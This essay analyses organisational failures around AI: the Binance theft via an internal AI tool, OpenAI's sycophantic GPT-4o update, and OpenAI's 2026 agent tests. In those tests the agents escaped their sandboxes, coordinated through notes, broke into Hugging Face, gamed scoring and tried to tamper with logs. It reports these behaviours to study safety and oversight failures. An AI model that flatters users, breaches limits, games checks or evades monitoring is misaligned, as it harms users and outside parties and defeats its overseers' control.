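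Lee Kwang-wook, a Korean lawyer, warns in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (2026) that a vendor's promise to take responsibility does not replace the customer's own legal duties. Under Korean privacy law, a company must still supervise any outside AI provider to which it gives personal data. He advises companies to settle in the contract who pays for damage, who fixes vulnerabilities and how soon the vendor must report an incident. A large bank could probably negotiate such terms, but a small firm that clicks "accept" on a standard agreement has little chance.

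In the model, a liability cap keeps the vendor's share of the loss small, so the vendor has less financial reason to fix the agent's flaws.

### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Insurers could give companies a reason to act by charging more to cover agents with broad permissions. In late 2025, several insurers prepared to exclude AI instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI liabilities. WR Berkley's exclusion would have applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at that time to apply its exclusions.

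Insurers' main worry was correlated losses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times, but companies that use the same model can have them at the same time because they share its flaws.

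Some insurers do cover AI. In 2025 Armilla, a startup, began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay out if an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, ties its coverage to an audit of the customer's agents against a standard it wrote itself. Insurers have so little loss history to work from that the premiums are partly guesses and give buyers only a rough idea of the risk.

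An exclusion might improve security, because a company that loses its coverage bears more of its own losses and, in the model, should then spend more on preventing them. This works only if its managers notice the exclusion and the company could survive the loss. Verisk's exclusions, however, apply to general liability policies, and companies usually insure against hacking under separate cyber policies.

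### How hackers robbed Binance

Binance is the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI attributed the October 29, 2026 theft from Binance to a North Korean hacking campaign called TraderTraitor. North Korea denies it. In *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, Muncaster (2026) describes the findings Binance published five days later.

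The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement. He installed a doctored copy of Homebrew, a common tool for adding software to Macs. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. By then the hackers had learned what he and his colleagues did.

In September someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. The company he claimed to represent did not exist, but the engineer went through several rounds of interviews, including a video call with its supposed chief executive (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The interviewers then had him download a coding test onto his work computer. The test contained malware that his security software missed.

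On October 20 the hackers used his computer to get into an internal AI tool, and with its help they took over the computers of the first engineer and a third engineer. The first engineer's computer held a token, a stored credential that let its holder install programs on Binance's systems. Nine days later the hackers used the token to run a script against the service that authorizes withdrawals. Within four minutes they took 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five wallets, and then took others.

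### What part the AI tool played

The published findings do not describe a prompt injection. The hackers already controlled an employee's computer, so they may have given the AI tool instructions as that employee. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' techniques but doesn't explain how the tool led to the other two machines, so prompt injection at that step is still possible.

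The distinction affects the remedy, because a model that resisted every hostile web page and email would still obey a hacker who had logged in as a legitimate user. Lee argues that for agents in general, confirming who is logged in is not enough, and a company must also check that it allows the requested action. Restricting what the tool could reach would have helped in either case.

Binance appears to have done the opposite earlier in the year. On November 28 its co-chief executive, He Yi, said the company had loosened some staff permissions while pushing to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reported that she thought overly broad access granted with the internal AI tools might have contributed to the theft, though Binance had not established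 the final technical cause. This resembles production pressure, but one remark made a month after the theft does not show who approved the changes or whether anyone objected.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that only the AI tool was new in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including the poisoned software, the fake recruiter and the overly broad deployment permission, and says "None of it required a model". He calls the hack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI. The earlier Cline attack also involved a victim's AI tool, but its consequences were far smaller.

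Segal is probably right about the individual techniques, but AI may still have mattered a good deal. The hackers might not have reached the deployment token without the tool, and Binance had loosened its permissions in order to use AI. This kind of mistake is old, but it can become more common when companies have AI as a new reason to loosen permissions.

### What Binance had been told

The fake interview was the most clearly foreseen part of the attack. In September 2024 the FBI publicly warned cryptocurrency companies that North Korean hackers were posing as recruiters and asking employees to run code as a "pre-employment test". It advised running any such code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted afterwards, on a device with no connection to the company. Three months later the FBI and Japanese police described how North Korea's TraderTraitor hackers had used a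 fake recruiter and a coding test to steal $308 million from DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange.

Binance had also caught the June infection and said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. That record could easily have reassured its managers. By the 3/n rule used for the shuttle flights, though, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5 percent per attempt after 57 failed attacks. At that rate, an exchange facing dozens of attempts a year should expect one to succeed before long. Even 5 percent may be too low a limit, since Binance could count only the attacks it noticed.

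The precautions look cheap compared with the loss. Segal says a disposable virtual machine costs nothing, though it is harder to get every engineer to use one, especially an engineer who is secretly applying for another job. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra says developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without disrupting their work. Still, if a $6.3 billion theft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $6.3 million a year. Under the 37 percent ceiling, that could justify spending up to about $2.3 million a year on prevention.

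Binance bore most of the financial loss from the theft, so externalities do not explain why it left itself exposed. Hours after the theft, the company promised in its *Security Incident Update* to cover all losses from its emergency fund and its own money. By October 31 it had replaced 98 percent of the affected tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). By November 3 its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, which left some $3.45 billion at large. Customers lost access to their money while Binance suspended withdrawals, and in the 46 hours after the suspension ended they withdrew $5.2 billion more than they deposited, as Chae Dong-su reported in *바이낸스, 도난 토큰 98% 메웠지만…* (2026). The theft also caused some harm to outsiders, since US agencies say such thefts help pay for North Korea's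 weapons. But Binance still had strong reason to prevent it. The company more likely underestimated the chance of a theft on this scale, or never connected its new AI permissions with that risk.

Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls, and is bringing in three outside firms to audit its security. It also tested its staff with a simulated phishing attack and warned the seven employees who failed that they could lose their jobs if they failed again. For real attacks, Segal thinks employers should instead promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward, because an engineer who suspects that an interview was fake must admit to job hunting on a company laptop in order to report it. He has no evidence that the Binance engineer kept quiet, but the warnings to those seven employees might discourage the next engineer from reporting an attack.

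## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: when good metrics outweighed testers' doubts

A company can harm its users with a product they like. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests and pleased the users who tried it early. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28 because it flattered people and encouraged bad ideas. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off, but they had no measurement to support this.

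### What researchers knew about sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, even when that makes its answers less accurate or useful. It arises because developers train chatbots partly to produce answers that people rate highly, and people often give high ratings to praise and agreement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic answers as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators".

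The researcher Ajeya Cotra warned in 2021 that training could produce "sycophant models" that pursue human approval above everything else. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic built a test for sycophancy and found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated views. Training on human feedback did not remove the tendency. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants, two of them from OpenAI, and found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

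OpenAI's staff had worried about a related danger even earlier. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In 2020, some employees argued that letting Replika, an app for creating AI companions, use OpenAI's technology was risky because emotionally vulnerable users were coming to depend on the app. Others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at the company, said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

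### How the update changed the model

OpenAI explained the failure in two postmortems. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, 2025, attributed the failure to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on May 2 with a more detailed account.

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on measures such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. It combines these scores, called reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce answers with a higher total. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

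A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

When w is 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering answer scores 0.66. Raising w to 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.68. The lead changes when w passes one third, even though each signal still gives each answer the same score. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published its real weights.

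### What OpenAI tested before the launch

Engineers made many versions of the update and picked the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They tried those on a small share of users in A/B tests, which compare how people respond to different versions of a product. One version, called HH internally, stood out.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Math, coding, chat performance and personality | Generally good |
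| Safety tests | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring versions |
| A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Sycophancy | No launch test existed | |

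In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had told them to avoid sycophancy. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not made that work part of the release process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was already developing tests for sycophancy, three years after Anthropic had one.

The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review. In that case, a specific complaint about excessive validation reached the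 decision-makers only as a vague impression.

### The decision and the rollback

OpenAI writes that it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". In its two postmortems, OpenAI does not name the people who decided. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and his team had come to treat the rate at which users returned daily or weekly as an important measure of success.

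The product team had figures for the benefit, but the testers had none for the harm because OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy. OpenAI therefore left the testers to show that HH was bad enough to stop, much as NASA left Thiokol's engineers to prove that the *Challenger* launch was unsafe. Without a test, the product team could not have shown that HH was not sycophantic either, so they would have lost the argument if OpenAI had given them the burden of proof.

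Delaying the update a few weeks to build or borrow a sycophancy test would have done OpenAI little harm, since the company expected the update to be subtle and the previous version was still available. But the decision to release it was less careless than it looks now. Testers who judge a chatbot's feel probably have some complaint about most versions, and a company that stopped for every complaint would release very little. OpenAI could also reverse an update quickly, while NASA could not reverse a launch.

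OpenAI did reverse this update quickly. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users soon complained about absurd praise. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours, so the problem lasted about five days.

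But OpenAI rolled back only to GG, the version it had released in late March. It told users that they now had a version with "more balanced behavior", although Altman, the chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to preserve measured gains in math, science and coding, again putting them ahead of a harm it could not yet measure.

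### Why short trials miss slow harm

OpenAI's A/B tests could measure within days whether people liked HH, but psychological dependence or a delusion may take months to develop. Suppose a version seriously harms 1 in 10,000 users, but only after two months of use. A one-week trial with a million users would find no harm, even though 100 of them would be harmed if they kept using it. Adding more users would not help, because the harm would not have begun. At the same rate, 50,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time would eventually be harmed.

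For harm that appears quickly, size is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from p₁ = 0.07 percent to p₂ = 0.10 percent, a trial would need roughly this many people on each version:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 148,000

The factor of 7.84 is standard for that chance of detection and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. OpenAI could easily have found 300,000 people for such a trial. But it would also have had to look for signs of psychosis, and in the spring of 2025 it was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

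Harm to users could even improve the trial's results, which rose when people came back, because someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot returns every day. OpenAI had some evidence of this problem from a month-long study of 981 people, part of its work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, but the finding is a good reason not to treat frequent use as proof of benefit.

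A trial lasting several months would have been awkward, because OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The company could instead have kept a small group of users on the older version after each release, then compared them with other users months later. This would not have prevented the first injuries, but it could have revealed a problem that developed slowly, without delaying the launch.

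### Users who came to harm

Altman and other leaders had received a warning in March, when people wrote to them to describe extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT, which seemed to understand these users as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said the messages got the new behavior "on our radar".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had discovered a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to alert national security agencies. Because the journalists went looking for such cases, their findings show that these crises happened but not how often ChatGPT caused one. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users, about 560,000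 people, showed possible signs of a crisis. That estimate doesn't show how often ChatGPT was the cause either, because many of those people might have had symptoms without ever using a chatbot.

Few of these crises can be blamed on HH with any confidence, because it was available for only a few days. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, two weeks before HH's release. He had been discussing suicide with ChatGPT since March. It sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His death and the other cases raise questions about GPT-4o in general, but OpenAI's admission of a mistake covers only the April update.

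### The lawsuits and OpenAI's reply

Adam's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They allege that ChatGPT became his "confidant and therapist", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports. They also allege that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, pointing out that the company already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

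In November 2025, seven more suits were filed on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". That claim is about the original launch in May 2024. The testers' doubts that OpenAI has acknowledged came almost a year later, so they do not confirm the claim.

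The harm may have extended beyond ChatGPT's users. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. Police say her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, Fortune (2025) reported. Soelberg's estate filed a separate federal suit over his suicide, and in April 2026 a judge refused to pause it while the state case continued, according to the Daily Journal (2026).

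OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It had conceded in August that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company tracks whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Many users do return for that reason, but return visits would also rise if some users were becoming dependent.

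In February 2026 a judge ordered that twelve cases be handled together and recommended San Francisco as the location. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam's father opposed it. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) contains the order and a memorandum in which the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI designed features such as persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms and sycophancy to foster dependency.

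By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Some of the newer suits concern medical advice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports a family's allegation that ChatGPT recommended the combination of drugs that killed their son, a student. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers an October suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT planned their daughter's withdrawal from her anti-seizure medication.

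State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states did on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

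### New release rules and the end of GPT-4o

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality and tendency to deceive, as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing this based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish the known limitations of even minor updates.

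There is good evidence that OpenAI adopted the sycophancy tests. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent on prompts designed to elicit them. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose lab compared the two models, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems but still unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

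The evidence that testers' impressions can now stop a launch is much weaker. OpenAI shelved a model over its behavior in September 2026, but that model had fallen short in alignment tests, so the company had measurements to rely on. The rule matters most when test results are good but testers are uneasy, as with HH.

The commercial pressure also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

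### Which step failed

OpenAI failed mainly at prioritization. It had recognized sycophancy as a fault, since it had told its models to avoid it. A specific remedy was also available, because other researchers had been testing for sycophancy since 2022. But OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, and it gave its testers' unease less weight than users' approval. It also partly failed at recognition. It had not grasped how many people were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so it treated sycophancy as a matter of tone when it could affect their mental health. OpenAI mobilized quickly once users complained in public, but the people in the most danger were less likely to complain, because many of them liked what ChatGPT was telling them.

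## OpenAI's July 2026 agent tests: warnings inside the lab

Before the April 2025 ChatGPT update, some of OpenAI's testers had only a feeling that something was off. Its staff had firmer evidence of a different danger in 2026, when they saw signs in late May, on June 27 and again on July 5 that AI agents were getting around the limits of their test and training environments. OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7, and within a week the agents had broken into another company.

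### The breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes and were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another. They escaped, shared what they found, and searched for the test's answers on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents' activity came from a research model OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI says that no human directed the attack and that its own customers' data was unaffected.

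### What staff knew from May to July

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26, 2026, with a timeline that begins in April. The report shows fairly clearly who had noticed what. It does not estimate what OpenAI would have lost by stopping at each point, so the losses described below are inferences from what was running at the time.

| Date | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | What they could have done, and the likely cost |
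|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training left a note on a shared server, asking other agents for a missing file. | Apparently nobody | Nothing, because nobody had seen the note |
| Late May | More agents exchanged notes, and some reached the internet when they were not allowed to. | An internal team saw an agent using the notes and some of the forbidden access. | Warn the security team, at almost no cost, or seek a pause in training |
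| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. | On-call staff, who traced the scanning to a cyber test and found the shared notes | Stop one test run, at the cost of a short delay |
| July 5 | OpenAI opened a security incident after heavy use by agents crashed the shared server. | Responders and their leaders, who learned that someone had gained administrator-level control | Halt cyber tests for a full investigation, perhaps for weeks |
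| July 7 | OpenAI resumed cyber tests on a rebuilt server. | The same leaders | Wait longer, at the cost of further delay |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | Apparently nobody | Nothing, without an alert |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool detected unusual use of credentials. | Security staff, who connected it to Hugging Face the next day | Stop the tests, which they then did |

OpenAI discovered its role partly by luck. The July 19 alert came from the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own network. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so they might have traced the attack eventually.

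Nobody seems to have noticed an earlier near miss at the time. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack. Still, if someone had spotted it, an agent attack on an outside company would no longer have been hypothetical.

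### The decision on June 27

The June 27 alert, two weeks before the breach, was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent it. The alert went to people whose job was to respond. They investigated and correctly concluded that agents in a cyber test were using the shared server to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI does not explain this advice. One possible reason is that strange traffic seemed less worrying once it was known to come from a hacking test, where agents are supposed to hack. But the agents were supposed to attack only the test's targets, and the server was part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Agents had gained administrator access to it the day before, but responders did not discover this until July 5.

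Stopping one run would have caused little disruption, but a longer halt could have delayed the release of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI uses these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. The Information reported in late June that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told staff that GPT-5.6 would go to a small group of partners in a limited preview. Altman described this as the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. The research model behind most of the attack, however, had no release date.

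A rough calculation shows how likely a serious incident had to be for a halt to make sense. Suppose that OpenAI could have stopped all cyber tests for a week on June 27, and that this would have prevented the breach. The breach later disrupted its research for at least a month. OpenAI stopped training the research model on July 25, and on August 26 its largest planned training run was still on hold. If a day of halted tests costs as much as a day of disrupted research, the halt is worthwhile when the probability p of such an incident satisfies

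30p > 7, so p > 0.23

A day without cyber tests probably costs much less than a day without frontier training. If it costs a tenth as much, the threshold falls to 0.7/30, or about 2 percent. Counting Hugging Face's losses would lower it further. However, OpenAI attributes some of its new precautions to the abilities of its next model, Astra, so the breach did not cause all of the later disruption.

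The responders knew that agents trained to find security flaws had already got around their isolation. They could reasonably have put the risk of a serious incident above 2 percent, though 23 percent would have been a high estimate to make from one alert. The calculation also assumes that a week-long halt would have given them enough time to fix the problem, which the shorter halt in July did not.

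### The restart on July 7

The shared server, which supplied agents with software packages, went down late on July 4. When responders investigated the next day, they found an unauthorized account and scripts that could run commands on it. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had used. OpenAI had a rebuilt server running by July 6 and resumed cyber tests a day later.

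Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8. About three days later they extracted the first secrets from a Hugging Face server. OpenAI's repairs, like Microsoft's early fixes for the Copilot for Word attack, blocked the known route, but the agents found another.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that time, or how significant the agents' communication was. Without that knowledge, they probably saw the incident as a server break-in that a rebuild would fix. The rebuild did erase the agents' messages. But the research model had been in training while agents were using the message board, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded unauthorized communication and attempts to exploit the environment. If the leaders had known that agents had been cooperating for weeks,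 they would have had more reason to ask whether the agents would do it again.

The breakdown in communication was worse than OpenAI's shorter account suggests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published on the same day as the technical report, contrasts what an internal team saw in late May with what leaders knew at the time of the July 5 incident. It omits the June 27 alert, which makes the failure look like ordinary structural secrecy between departments. The on-call staff who handled that alert were responsible for handling incidents, and they had identified the message board eight days before July 5. Either the information did not reach the leaders from within the incident response operation itself, or it did and they did not grasp its importance.

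### "Could" and "should"

OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary it writes that they "should have". The summary's wording is more candid because it amounts to an admission that the company fell short, not just that an earlier response was possible, though the two documents may simply have had different editors. In the summary, OpenAI also lists weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings among the causes of the incident.

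Both sentences include the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight", and OpenAI does not specify which signals it means. Hindsight matters much more for the May 12 note, which was one small file on a busy server, than for June 27. By then, on-call staff had established that agents were communicating through a server meant only for installing software and were using it to move through the network. That was enough to show that the isolation was failing, whether or not staff could foresee an attack on Hugging Face.

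### Why internal tests had fewer safeguards

OpenAI's public products have several protections that these tests lacked. Classifiers block dangerous cybersecurity requests before they reach the model, standing instructions tell agents to stay within bounds, and in the coding product a second model can review risky actions. OpenAI switched the classifiers off to find out the most its models could do. If a filter blocked every hacking task, OpenAI would learn little about how well a model can hack and might then release the model with protections that are too weak.

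The other protections may have mattered more to the outcome. After the incident, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same test more than a hundredfold. But using them in the test would also have changed what it measured, since an attacker who stole the model could remove them.

OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. It used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The need for accurate measurement does not explain why nobody was watching, because a monitor that only alerts staff does not change the model's abilities. OpenAI would have had to pay for the computing power and for people to answer the alerts.

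OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for the review using what it learned from the incident. But the agents often stated plainly what they were doing. While using a leaked Hugging Face credential, one wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." A fairly crude monitor would have had a good chance of catching that.

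### The employees' emails

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say they were worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times saw the emails and reported on them on September 29, in an article Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI then added no security measures.

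OpenAI's executives considered the employees' warning and rejected it; contrary to the headline, they did not ignore it. Blocked information therefore cannot explain this decision, though it might explain the restart on July 7. The warning was also specific enough to identify a remedy, so the case meets the test for a foreseen failure. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

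In their reported answer, the executives discussed the schedule and did not say that the monitoring was adequate or that the risk was small. They may still have had a defensible reason. Employees at a fast-growing company ask for more monitoring of many things, and a few sentences from an email exchange do not show what else the executives knew.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) describes the Times article more fully. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of security, make most day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman is not closely involved. This does not establish who answered the emails. Two employees said that colleagues had raised concerns about the tests for months, and that managers ignored the concerns or acted very slowly. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report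 seriously and has dedicated channels for them. He acknowledged that it needed to improve its safety work faster.

Outside researchers described similar treatment. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way to read employees' internal messages. OpenAI first objected to Hacktron's testing methods, and Stuckey wrote that it was regrettable the researchers had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the flaw. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised computer. His report stalled until he contacted Stuckey and other people he knew at OpenAI, which then fixed the flaw.

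Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's top leaders and board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Those employees mainly feared that outsiders would steal OpenAI's technology. They did not predict the July attack, but their accounts are evidence of how the company ranked security against speed. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work under strict access controls.

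### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI let a small outside team examine the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, joined them under contract. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report spending six days at OpenAI. They had planned on two, and OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, according to a passage a reader quotes in the comments on LessWrong's copy of the report.

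*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board. Within four hours, the agents had a method of cheating that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI removed some material from the investigators' report before publication, but the investigators write that, except where noted, none of it was important to their conclusions.

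The team could establish much less about OpenAI's staff, because it was there to study the agents and OpenAI defined the incident as running from July 7 to July 13. That period begins on the day the tests resumed, after all the warnings that might have prevented the attack. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked key findings of OpenAI's investigation, but OpenAI had hired it to assist OpenAI's lawyers. The public record of who knew what therefore comes mostly from OpenAI and from employees who spoke to journalists.

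METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyze the training data. This access would help explain why agents misbehave. To find out why staff let a test continue, investigators would also need the staff's messages and permission to interview them.

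### The dismissal of three safety researchers

By October 2 OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood. The third, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so safety work can catch up.

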